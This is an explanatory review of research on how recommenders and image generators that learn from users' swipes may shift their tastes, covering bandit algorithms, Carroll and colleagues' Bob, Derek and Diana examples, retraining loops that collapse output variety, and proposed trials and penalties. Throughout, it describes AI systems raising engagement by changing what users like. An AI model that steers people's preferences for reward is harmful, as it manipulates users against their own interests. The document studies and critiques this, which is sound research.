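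UCB and Thompson sampling can end up favouring a style because showing it has made the user like it, even though neither algorithm is designed to influence anyone.

Carroll and colleagues argue that defending the total of momentary ratings, on the grounds that Bob really is happier as a conspiracy theorist, requires two assumptions. One is that we can add up a person's welfare over time, and the other is that a rating of 100 from one version of Bob is worth the same as a 100 from another. Philosophers dispute both. If the original Bob's rating should reflect how much he objects to decades of false beliefs, he could lower it until influencing him no longer raised the total. But the influenced Bob could raise his rating in response, and we couldn't tell from the ratings which of them to believe.

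### Whose preferences should count?

Policymakers face a similar problem with nudges, which influence people's choices without removing any options, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", but this test is ambiguous if the nudge changes the values they judge by. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses the objection that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, his proposed test requires a person to approve both before and after the nudge, taking into account their values at other times.

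Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the original test gives no unique answer for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever option they took. The same could happen on a smaller scale in an image app. If a user would be content with neon after a month of neon, or with watercolours after a month of watercolours, the designer can't use their later approval to decide which to show.

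Using the preferences a user had before the session avoids this circularity, but may hold the user to a view they have good reason to abandon. Carroll and colleagues illustrate another problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

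Another option is to use the preferences Derek would have if he knew more and thought more clearly. This is attractive in principle because it could rule out both Bob's later beliefs and Derek's initial ambition. But nobody can observe these preferences. People's answers reflect their moods, biases and limited knowledge, and correcting for these would require a reliable model of how each distorts those answers.

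Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that a system could have when preferences change:

| Goal | How the system judges each moment | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at that moment | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | It does so even if there is only one round |
| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | It makes Derek a miserable poet, and keeps a Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist that way |
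| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | It still makes Derek a poet, and can't credit improvements that the system brings about |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system must leave preferences to develop as they would have without it | It often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, looking only one step ahead | It serves clickbait |
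| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick the set, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system below inaction | It often permits nothing but inaction |

ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) generalises Pettigrew's test and is the most cautious of the eight about disagreement between a person's possible selves. Among the policies that no possible self considers worse than inaction, it selects one that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off. Only inaction qualifies for Bob, because the original Bob objects to any conspiracy theories, and for Derek, because Derek the poet would object to any encouragement.

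An image generator has no obvious form of inaction, because every image it shows may influence the user. The designer would have to choose a baseline, such as random images or no app at all. If the baseline is random images, an app could show many neon images without counting as more influential, as long as random images would have changed the user in the same way.

Carroll and colleagues' most important example for this question is an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired, lying on the sofa, and doesn't want the trainer to nudge her. If it does, she becomes energetic and wants to be nudged, even at times when she is tired. The example has the same numbers as Bob's, but many people would think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. No formula based only on the ratings and how they change can give both answers. A regret bound uses even less information,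 since it depends only on the rewards.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately kept the examples simple and made up the numbers. The examples prove that each goal can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail for real users. They also assume that the system knows all of a person's possible preferences and how its actions change them. Real systems don't know this, so choosing a goal would be even harder in practice.

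### Replies and later proposals

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They also write that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which is slightly too strong. Inaction always meets ParetoUD's requirement that a policy be no worse than inaction, but ParetoUD rules it out if another policy is better by one set of preferences and no worse by the rest. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, ParetoUD has the system encourage a man called Charlie to drink more water.

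Kanwal and Tran's broader argument is that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not necessarily bad, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. In their proposal, a system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being within several limits. It must not:

- create lasting conflict between what the person wants now and their longer-term goals and values
- lead them somewhere they would reject on looking back
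- change their preferences too far or too fast
- make their factual beliefs less accurate.

When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

These limits would separate some of the hard cases. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. But the limit on false beliefs hardly applies to a preference for neon, which isn't a factual belief. Approval on looking back has the weakness that Pettigrew discusses, because in Kanwal and Tran's formula the person judges by the preferences they have at the end. The cap on preference change would have to prevent the system from creating that approval. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure each quantity and where to set each limit, and they don't test the proposal.

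*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines the related problem of moral judgments that shift while people give feedback to an AI system. Some shifts are legitimate, such as when people work out what they think by considering more cases. Others may happen because people give less thought to later questions, and a designer might want to ignore those. The designer can give recent answers more weight if the change is legitimate, or use methods that tolerate noise if the inconsistency is random.

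SwipeGANSpace suggests giving recent swipes more weight. This would treat every recent change in a user's swipes as legitimate, whether the user had found a better idea, had become tired, or had come to like what the app kept showing.

### What if there was no settled taste to protect?

Users often arrive without a taste of their own, though the case for protecting them from steering seems to assume they have one. Kanwal and Tran review research suggesting that people often construct preferences while choosing, and that choices change preferences most when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Someone who needs an avatar for a new job may have no opinion about beards until they see the first bearded face, so an app that avoided all influence would be useless to them.

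Discovery can be the main reason to use an image generator. Nakashima and colleagues told their participants that the final image didn't have to match what they had first imagined, and several were content with one that didn't. One participant thought the best sessions combined small adjustments with an occasional large change they could choose to follow. A generator that kept strictly to the user's first description would have removed the large changes this participant valued.

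A person's first description can also reflect influences they wouldn't defend. Before the sessions, more than 92% of participants described the receptionist and the childcare worker as female. Nakashima and colleagues attribute this kind of uniformity to preconceptions about the jobs. An app that treated the first description as the user's true preference would reproduce the stereotype. A change during a session is therefore not necessarily a loss of independence.

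A system that learns from people's responses can also benefit them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than rankings by overall popularity, though some gained much more than others. In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2023) defend some nudges even when the nudges shape the preferences people would use to judge them. Their defence depends on how people learn what they prefer.

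Although these are good reasons not to treat every change as harm, they don't justify an app settling the user's taste in whichever direction earns most. *nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022), a post on an Oxford practical ethics blog, argues that nudges can wrong even people who have no settled preference. When someone chooses between two careers that neither reason nor desire ranks for them, they exercise "formative autonomy" by deciding what kind of person to be. A nudge towards a career in law may take that decision away from them, even though it overrides no existing preference.

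The argument is much weaker for a single image, because few people see a choice between neon and watercolours as a choice about what kind of person to be. It is stronger for an avatar that represents someone at work, or for a profile that shapes thousands of images over several years. In those cases a user might reasonably want a say in how their taste develops, even if they had none when they started.

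### Telling discovery from steering

One sign of the difference is whether the user knows about the influence. In the card-trick experiment, people who noticed a swap could discount it and mostly kept their original choice. One SwipeGANSpace participant asked for a short description of how each new face differed from the last, and Nakashima and colleagues suggest highlighting the parts that had changed. These additions would make the faces easier to compare, but they wouldn't tell users how their own choices had changed. An app could do that with a message such as "You now like twice as many neon images as you did in May."

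Awareness isn't enough by itself, though. People know that advertisements are trying to persuade them and buy things anyway.

An app that influences someone badly also does less damage if it makes going back easy. The participant whose preference shifted from men towards women and back again could return because the search kept offering both. Another participant wanted to be able to reject both images, because having to pick one "led me in a completely different path". A change that is hard to undo calls for more care beforehand, but it isn't proof of steering. Someone who discovers watercolours and never loses interest in them may welcome the change.

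A user's approval is most informative when the system couldn't have caused it. Approval after a long run of neon images is weak evidence, since the images may have caused it. Approval beforehand is more independent. A user can't approve of a particular taste before knowing what it is like, but they can approve of a process for changing their taste. Someone who turns on a "surprise me" setting has agreed to have their taste broadened, but not to have it narrowed to whatever gets the most swipes. Carroll and colleagues' model can't explicitly represent preferences about being changed, and they suggest adding them.

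It also matters whether the system gains from the change itself. Discovery and steering both raise the number of likes, so a rise alone doesn't show which one happened. Suppose a user likes 60% of images in their current favourite style. They have never seen an etching but would like 80% of them from the start. They would like 50% of neon images at first and 90% after seeing a hundred. An algorithm that had all this information but scored every style by the user's starting tastes would switch to etchings, because 80% is more than 60%, but not to neon, because 50% is less. If an app chooses neon for the sake of future likes, it does so because neon will change the user's tastes.

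This comparison is the closest of the four to the definition of steering, but it can't settle every case. The user may like only half of the first neon images because they haven't yet learned what to look for, as is common with jazz or abstract painting. Neon would then fail the comparison, even though a user who had asked the app to teach them to enjoy new styles might want what the app did. The designer would also need to know how the user would have responded to each style before the app had any effect, and a record of swipes on the images the app chose to show doesn't contain that.

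## What changes when the generator is retrained on users' choices?

SwipeGANSpace's bandit searches a generator that never changes. If it neglects beards for 40 rounds, StyleGAN can still draw them, and a user who starts again has the full range of faces. This is no longer true if a company retrains the generator on the images users pick. Each new version makes more images like the ones people chose and fewer like the ones they passed over, and users can't choose an image the generator has stopped making.

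Parts of such a loop already exist. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that Midjourney shows four images for each prompt, and that the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones users asked to enlarge. A new model trained on JourneyDB is therefore trained on users' choices.

Standard regret can miss the loss to users when a generator becomes worse at watercolours, because neon then looks better by comparison. Policy regret can in principle account for how the generator would have developed under other choices. But the batching guarantee requires the effects of past choices to disappear after a few rounds, and the effects of retraining may last longer.

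### If tastes stay fixed

Ferbach and colleagues study repeated retraining for users whose tastes never change. The generator makes K images, a user picks one, and the next generator trains on the picks. The user picks each image with probability proportional to e^(reward), which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The theory assumes that each new generator exactly reproduces the distribution of picked images.

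Suppose half of a generator's images are neon and half are watercolours. Users see two at a time, and when they see one of each, they pick neon 60% of the time. If neon's current share is p, its share in the next version is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6.

The first term covers pairs in which both images are neon, and the second covers mixed pairs. Neon's share rises to 55% after one round and 89% after ten. It would reach 98% after ten rounds if users chose from a very large set each time. A mild preference leads to an extreme result because each version of the generator starts from the mix that earlier choices produced.

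Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises to the highest level the original generator could produce, while the variance of the reward falls to zero. The loss per round therefore shrinks to zero, which is a success by the standard of regret, but every image with a lower reward disappears from the generator's output.

Mixing in real data limits the effect. If half of the training data in the example always came from a fixed collection with equal numbers of neon images and watercolours, neon would settle at about 55%. If only a tenth did, it would settle at about 79%. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the generator can move from the real data, provided that users' picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of images users choose from. With four images, that is less than a quarter.

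They also tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. An image classifier stood in for the user and favoured aeroplanes. Within ten rounds of retraining on the simulated user's picks alone, the output had collapsed to aeroplanes. In another run, the simulated user favoured any image the classifier could identify confidently, whatever its class. The output still became increasingly uneven across classes, presumably because some are easier to identify than others.

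### If tastes follow the generator

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add endogenous drift to this loop. They describe the users' shared taste by a list of numbers, the preference vector, and describe each image by a list of features of the same length. An image's reward is higher the better the two lists match. Each round has three steps:

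1. Users choose among K images from the current generator. The chance of picking an image is proportional to e^(τ × reward), where τ is the sharpness of choice. At τ = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they nearly always pick the best match.
2. The platform trains the next generator on a mixture. A share η consists of users' picks, and the rest is reference data, a fixed collection such as real photographs.
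3. Tastes move towards the average features of the new generator's output: new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average features. The speed β is between 0 and 1.

With no reference data, the system can come to rest at any single image (or class of images), where the generator makes nothing else and users' tastes match it completely. Under the lock-in theorem, if the generator already makes one kind of image often enough and users' tastes are already close enough to that kind's features, the share of all other images shrinks towards zero at a geometric rate. Those features must also differ from every other kind's, since users' choices can't separate images that look the same to them.

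For the class features in Wei and colleagues' experiment, "often enough" means that the eventual winner must make up more than seven eighths of the output at the start. The theorem therefore shows that a near-monopoly reinforces itself, but not that a small early lead grows into one.

Their other main theorem concerns reference data. If η is small enough, any two starting points move closer together in every round, so all of them lead to the same final generator and tastes. Varied reference data therefore protect variety, but they do not protect the user's original taste, which has no influence on the outcome. If the reference data contained equal numbers of all ten classes, someone who at first liked only aeroplanes would end up liking every class about equally. The platform determines final tastes when it chooses the reference data and η. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could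 use the same method to filter out particular content, and they call for openness about which attributes it preserves.

### The aeroplane experiment

Wei and colleagues tested the model on CIFAR-10, with a preference vector of ten numbers, one per class. In the main runs, the vector started at 1 for aeroplanes and 0 for the other nine classes. In each round, the generator made 10,000 images, a formula selected 5,000 of them with τ = 5, and the generator trained on 5,000 images in the chosen mixture. The preferences then shifted with β = 0.01.

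With no reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the preference vector initially put all its weight on cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% reference data, drawn equally from all classes, the output stayed close to evenly divided among the classes in both cases. Without reference data, the initially preferred class also came to dominate the output of a different image model and a small language model trained on news articles.

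The users in these experiments were simulated. A classifier assigned the features, and formulas determined the users' choices and how their tastes changed. The experiments therefore test whether real, imperfect neural networks behave roughly as the equations predict, not whether people's tastes follow a generator.

The simulations also provide little evidence that changing tastes cause lock-in. The simulated users wanted only aeroplanes from the start, and Ferbach and colleagues had already produced the same collapse with a fixed taste of the same strength. At β = 0.01, users kept about 82% of their original preference after 20 rounds, so their tastes changed little. Wei and colleagues found that changing β affected the speed of the collapse but not its pattern. Raising β to 0.3 slowed the collapse because the generator's initially balanced output drew users' tastes away from aeroplanes.

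In the same equations, the speed at which users' tastes adapt can decide the outcome. Suppose a generator makes 90% neon images and 10% watercolours. Users choose from many images at a time and at first would pick a watercolour over a neon image 55% of the time. If their tastes are fixed, watercolours overtake neon after 11 rounds and eventually replace it. At β = 0.01, watercolours take 15 rounds to overtake neon. At β = 0.3, a single round of mostly neon output is enough to make users prefer neon, which then takes over. An experiment that started with the generator and the users favouring different classes could test whether this also happens with real networks.

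### Why the stable runs were stable

The stability theorem does not explain the runs with 90% reference data. It requires η × (L + 2M) to be below 1. Here L = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) bounds how strongly a change in the generator affects the next round, and M = 2τe^(4τ) bounds the effect of a change in tastes. Both grow very quickly with τ. The table applies the condition to users who, like those in the experiment, begin by wanting only aeroplanes.

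| Sharpness τ | Chance of picking an aeroplane over a cat | Largest share of users' picks the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.0004% |
| 5 (main experiment) | 99% | 0.00000001% |

At τ = 5, the limit is just under 10⁻¹⁰, or about one image in ten billion. The experiment used a share of 0.1, about a billion times larger. Wei and colleagues note that their constants describe the worst case and that larger shares can work in practice, which is plausible. But the runs don't confirm the theorem, because they are so far from meeting its condition.

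Arithmetic explains most of the result. If 90% of the training data is always reference data with equal numbers of ten classes, each class makes up between 9% of the total, if users never pick it, and 19%, if they pick nothing else. If half is reference data, aeroplanes can't exceed 55%, and in the experiment they settled at around 50%. These limits hold whatever users' tastes are, provided the generator reproduces its training mixture.

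After 20 rounds, the images from the aeroplane and cat runs looked similar, but each set of simulated users still had most of its original preference. The runs therefore did not establish that all starting points lead to the same tastes. If the platform had then removed the reference data, the two generators would probably have diverged.

### Choosing the reference data

Some kinds of reference data cost more to collect than others, so Wei and colleagues look for the cheapest set that keeps chosen classes above a minimum share. They assume that users never pick the protected classes, so the reference data alone must supply the minimum. For each value of η, standard software can easily solve the resulting problem, and they then choose the η with the lowest cost.

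In the test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8% of the output. The researchers assigned them costs of 25 to 30 per image, compared with 1 for an aeroplane or a car. The table shows the results after 20 rounds with users who initially wanted aeroplanes.

| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Lowest share of a protected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of all classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
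| Equal numbers of all classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed collection | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed collection met the target for a third less than the uniform collection that also met it. The saving over the best uniform collection is probably smaller, since a share between 50% and 80% might have been enough.

The savings come from leaving out other classes. About 97% of the designed collection consists of the four protected classes and the rest is cars, with no birds, cats, deer or dogs. The design does nothing to prevent unprotected classes from disappearing. A platform that used this method for art styles would have to list every style it wanted to keep, including any whose value nobody had noticed yet.

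The method did less well with the language model. Wei and colleagues aimed to keep world news at 15% or more of the output, but the designed collection achieved 14%, even though they had raised the target in the calculation to allow for the model's imperfect learning. Reference data may also fail if someone manipulates the choices. In a related CIFAR-10 experiment with fixed tastes, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend against such manipulation.

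### One generator, many users

When each user has their own bandit and the generator is fixed, one person's swipes needn't affect anyone else's images. Once a shared generator is retrained on everyone's choices, those choices affect the images all users see. If most users pick neon, the next version offers more neon even to people who prefer watercolours, and their tastes may start to change.

Wei and colleagues' main model gives all users a single preference vector, so it can't show whether different users grow more alike. In an appendix they suggest an extension with several groups that each move towards the shared generator's average output, but they leave its behaviour as an open question. If all groups adapt at the same speed β, the formula implies that their tastes converge. The difference between any two groups is multiplied by 1 − β in every round, whatever the generator makes. At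 β = 0.01 it halves in 69 rounds, and at β = 0.3 in about two. This assumes that everyone responds to the same average, so it might not hold if each user saw a personal selection.

Groups of users with different, fixed tastes can preserve some variety in a generator's output. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a retraining loop in which one taste governs a share q of the choices and another governs the rest. If the tastes are far enough apart, the generator keeps making both kinds of image, in proportions close to q and 1 − q, even without reference data. If the tastes are too similar, the output can collapse to a compromise between them.

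Their CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that minorities do worse than this theory predicts. They measured variety by entropy, which we can convert into the number of equally common classes with the same entropy.

| Tastes governing the choices | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, split 70% to 30% | 1.0 |
| Two, split 60% to 40% | 2.2 |
| Two, split equally | 3.0 |
| Five, split equally | 5.4 |

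With users split 70–30 between two tastes, the output was almost as uniform as with a single taste. Under the theorem, the minority's images should keep a share close to 30% if the tastes are well separated. Either the two tastes were not separate enough, or imperfect retraining eliminates minority tastes more easily than exact retraining would. Even with five equal groups, the output kept only about half of the original variety.

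Falahati and colleagues assume that tastes never change. If the groups' tastes also converge, as in Wei and colleagues' extension, the differences between them that preserved variety gradually disappear. The generator could then stop offering images a user used to like, and the user might not miss them because their own tastes have changed.

### Are generated images becoming more alike?

Evidence from current image models covers parts of this loop. Companies usually make these models more appealing by training a reward model on many people's choices, then tuning the generator to score highly on it. The closest evidence comes from this approach. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to FLUX, a widely used image generator, and measured variety with 3,200 prompts that asked for different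 faces, styles, layouts and lighting. One standard tuning method raised the preference score from 0.310 to 0.367 but lowered the score for coverage of artistic styles from 0.179 to 0.044. Faces also became more alike, even when the prompts asked for different people.

This narrowing isn't inevitable. Chen and colleagues' own method, which corrects for the reward model's bias towards a glossy look, raised style coverage to 0.253 and also improved the preference score. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) also reports greater variety at the same level of preference, using varied prompts and a reward for diversity. The reward model stayed fixed in both cases, so the results are about over-optimising for a record of past choices rather than changes in what people like.

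Some of the sameness in generated images arises without any user choices. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) states that current models often produce homogeneous images. Another team repeatedly had one model draw an image, a second describe it, and the first draw from that description. According to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), the images quickly converged on a few generic themes, such as cityscapes and pastoral landscapes, however varied the starting prompts were. The image generator was Stable Diffusion XL, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025). Nobody retrained the models or chose among the images in this experiment, so a platform can't assume that its users' tastes are the cause when its output narrows.

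People's use of generators can also become less varied. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety across users. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) analysed more than six million prompts from CivitAI, a site where people share image models and pictures. Between October 2023 and April 2024, the wording became more repetitive as users adopted popular tags, and prompts with similar wording tended to produce similar images.

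The CivitAI data don't show whether anyone's taste changed. The number of monthly users rose from about 8,000 to 21,000, and newcomers were the largest group throughout, so the trend may come from who joined. People may also copy a popular tag because it improves the picture, even if their taste hasn't narrowed. The subjects users asked for stayed relatively stable over the seven months.

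## How can preference drift be detected and limited?

Like the CivitAI prompts, a record of swipes doesn't show why people made their choices. Detecting drift requires two things that such records lack: a measure of preferences that doesn't depend on which images the algorithm showed, and a comparison between people who saw different images by chance. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit drift, but they have tried most of them only on simulated users.

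### What swipe records leave out

A user who swipes right on more and more neon images may be discovering a taste they already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models this possibility by assuming that people infer their own preferences from what they consume. Their evaluations can shift, and even look inconsistent, while their true preferences stay the same. In this model, people learn most by trying one good at a time, because they can then tell what they are reacting to.

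Random assignment doesn't settle whether preferences have changed if researchers measure only behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* studied a campaign of short videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to bed. The platform promoted the videos late at night to a randomly chosen group, whose late-night use rose by about 14% that week. Eight weeks later, the group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher than the control group's.

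To find out whether the recommender or its users had changed, the researchers measured separately what the recommender served and how often people watched it. The recommendations had shifted lastingly, as described earlier, and people had also become more likely to watch the videos they were served in almost every category. The researchers think the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category, though they can't exclude a change in how people felt about the platform. Ratings of videos that the recommender hadn't chosen would have helped to decide between these explanations.

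### A trial for an image generator

A trial could use a generator that stays the same throughout, four styles of image, and people who haven't used the generator before. Each person completes ten daily sessions of 50 swipes. Chance decides which of three groups they join:

- In the bandit group, UCB picks the style of each image using the person's own swipes.
- In the random group, all four styles are equally likely every time.
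- In the recording group, each person sees the exact sequence that the bandit showed to a randomly chosen user in an earlier pilot.

In the bandit group, someone who sees mostly neon images and ends up liking them may have liked them from the start. The recordings address this problem because people who see a recording don't influence its content, so their own tastes can't explain why it contains so much neon.

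Every participant rates the same 40 test images, ten per style, from 0 to 100 before the first session, after the last one and a week later. The sessions never include these images. After the third rating, participants look through 80 new images, 20 per style, and rate the test images again. This last step checks whether they had simply not seen enough of the other styles.

The first of two main comparisons is between the bandit and random groups. The researchers take each person's favourite style from the first ratings and calculate how much its lead over the other three styles changes. A style that came first partly by luck will tend to lose some of its lead, but random assignment makes this equally likely in both groups.

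For the recording and random groups, the researchers calculate how much people's ratings of the recording's most common style change relative to their ratings of the other three styles. To do this for the random group, they match each person with a recording that the person never sees.

The experiments on choice described earlier found an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, a single comparison at the usual 5% significance level needs about 250 people per group. Testing both comparisons at 2.5% raises this to about 305. If one person in five drops out, the trial has to recruit about 1,150 people. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many.

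| Difference from the random group | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| None, although the bandit collects more likes | The bandit found tastes that people already had |
| Present after the last session but gone a week later | A temporary change in perception or mood |
| Present a week later but gone after the 80 new images | People hadn't seen enough of the other styles |
| Still present after the 80 new images | The images changed people's tastes |

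The last result in both comparisons would be good evidence of steering if the change also raised the reward. If it did, people who saw neon recordings should swipe right on neon more often in the final session than people in the random group.

Drift in opposite directions can cancel out in group averages, so the researchers should also compare how far each person's ratings moved in either direction. Random images may change tastes too. A fourth group that only rates the test images would reveal this, but it would require about 380 more people.

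Kanwal and Tran point out that answering questions about preferences can help form them, so the ratings themselves may have an influence. Since every group answers the same questions, this alone shouldn't produce a difference between the groups, but it could make people more or less responsive to the images.

A working app could permanently keep a small random group and occasionally ask its users about images the bandit hasn't chosen. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) suggests such questions are worth asking. On the film site MovieLens, a person's own guess about a particular film predicted their later rating better than all the recommender's signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals cut prediction error by a quarter. However, people ignored most of the prompts, so the answers may not represent everyone.

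### Recommending so that tastes stay put

If exposure does change tastes, an app could choose images whose effects cancel out. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out when this is possible. They represent a user's taste and each image as arrows of length 1. The user's rating is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After each image,

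new taste = old taste + η × rating × image,

rescaled to length 1. The step size η sets how easily the user changes. A liked image attracts the user's taste, while a disliked one has a negative rating and repels it.

Suppose the taste is (1, 0), the image is (0.6, 0.8) and η is 0.5. The rating is 0.6, so the new taste is (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.18, 0.24), or (0.98, 0.20) after rescaling. The user would now rate the same image 0.75. After ten showings the rating would be almost 1, but the match between the user's current and original tastes would have fallen from 1 to 0.62.

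Low regret is therefore very easy to achieve in this model. Repeating this image loses less than 1 point in total compared with a perfect rating of 1 in every round, however long the user stays. Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeating any image the user likes even slightly keeps regret below a constant. The algorithm can learn almost nothing about the user and still have low regret, because the user adapts to it.

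They then change the reward to the match between the current taste and the original one. By this measure, repeating a single image has linear regret unless the image matches the original taste exactly. A random mix of images can do much better. For example, if the app shows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) equally often, the sideways pulls cancel on average and the taste can stay near (1, 0).

This method requires several conditions:

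- The available images must surround the taste. If they all lie on its neon side and the user likes them all, every mix pulls towards neon.
- The mix must pull most strongly along the original taste. Showing (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) equally often also balances at (1, 0), but any small departure then tends to grow, because the images lie too far to either side.
- The user must become less impressionable over time, with η falling in proportion to 1/t. If η stays constant, each new image keeps knocking the taste off course.
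- The app must know the original taste. Dean and Morgenstern show that exact ratings of sufficiently varied images can reveal it, at least among similar possible tastes, but leave noisy ratings to future work. Swipes are very noisy.

Dean and Morgenstern don't measure how much this protection lowers ratings, but the example allows a rough estimate. The mix of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) gets an average rating of at most 0.8, or 40 points over 50 images. Repeating one of them gets about 49.6 points with η at 0.5, because the user comes to like it. If the two images were closer to the user's taste and each rated 0.98, the mix would get about 49. An image generator has an advantage over a film catalogue here because it can make new images on either side of a user's taste.

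The theorem gives no assurance for a single session, because throughout the first 50 rounds its bound on how far the user's taste has moved is larger than the farthest it could possibly move, whatever the constants.

### Predicting the change before deployment

A trial detects drift only after people have used the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting it beforehand. (This work came before the paper about Bob and Diana.) Their method uses records of the menus that earlier recommenders showed and the items that users picked:

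1. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. Nobody can observe the true preferences, so training tests the estimate indirectly. A formula for how people choose turns it into a prediction of the user's next pick.
2. The new recommender proposes a menu to a simulated user, and the network predicts what the user would pick.
3. The simulation adds that pick to the history and repeats the process, which gives a forecast of how the user's preferences would change.

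The designer then scores the predicted picks by the user's preferences at the time, by their starting preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random menus. A system that scores well only on the first measure may do so because it has changed the user's preferences. To discourage this, Carroll and colleagues train a recommender to maximise all three scores with equal weight.

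The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated users over sessions of ten choices. Here the researchers used the users' true preferences instead of the network's estimates.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises the whole session | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
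| Maximises all three scores over the session | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning for the whole session brought more engagement than maximising the next response, but the result would have been worth nothing to users judged by their original preferences. Adding the other two scores largely prevented this. It also cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a fall of about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

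The method also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on the network's simulated users. The sum of the three scores was 15.52, against 16.05 with the true dynamics. But the network overestimated the sum for the recommender that maximised only engagement, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimates still ranked the two systems correctly, so a designer could use them to choose between the systems, but perhaps not to decide whether either was safe enough to release.

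All this evidence comes from simulated users. In the simulation, users with some preferences chose more predictably, so the recommender gained by moving users towards those preferences. The network also received the formula for how users choose, although a test with a somewhat wrong formula gave similar accuracy. Random menus shifted preferences too, in the opposite direction from the engagement-maximising systems. The trial described above could test the method on real people by comparing the method's predictions for the random and recording groups with their actual ratings.

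### When a recommender amplifies a preference

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study a recommender that gives each item a score, converts the score into a predicted chance of a like, and updates its model of the user after each response. They assume that users like items with positive scores more than predicted and items with negative scores less. Under their formula, for a user of medium sensitivity, an item with a predicted 62% chance of a like actually has a 79% chance. The system raises its prediction, and the actual chance then rises above the new prediction too.

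Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary in every feature the system uses, this process has only one resting point, where the system has no estimate of the user's taste. From any other starting point, the estimate becomes steadily more extreme. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the user's preferences are always stronger than the system predicts. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) object that the model may have the causes wrong, because in the model the system's estimate directly changes the user's preferences, whereas a real user reacts to the images and never sees the estimate.

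One remedy is to make the system update its model of the user more slowly. This reduced amplification in simulations, but the theorem holds for any learning speed, so slower updates can only delay the process. Slower updating is also the opposite of the remedy for exogenous drift, which is to give recent swipes more weight, so a designer needs something like the trial to know which kind of drift is occurring.

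In a simulation, removing most of the problematic items didn't stop the system from amplifying the rest for interested users. Even when such items made up only 0.1% of the collection, the system became more and more likely to show them. It reached them through borderline items that had something in common with both problematic and unproblematic items.

Facebook tested another remedy on users whose recommended videos had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity for a week. For a treatment group, it multiplied the scores of videos with borderline nudity by 0.1. The test lasted three weeks, with 37,000 people in each group. The treatment group saw progressively less of this content, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

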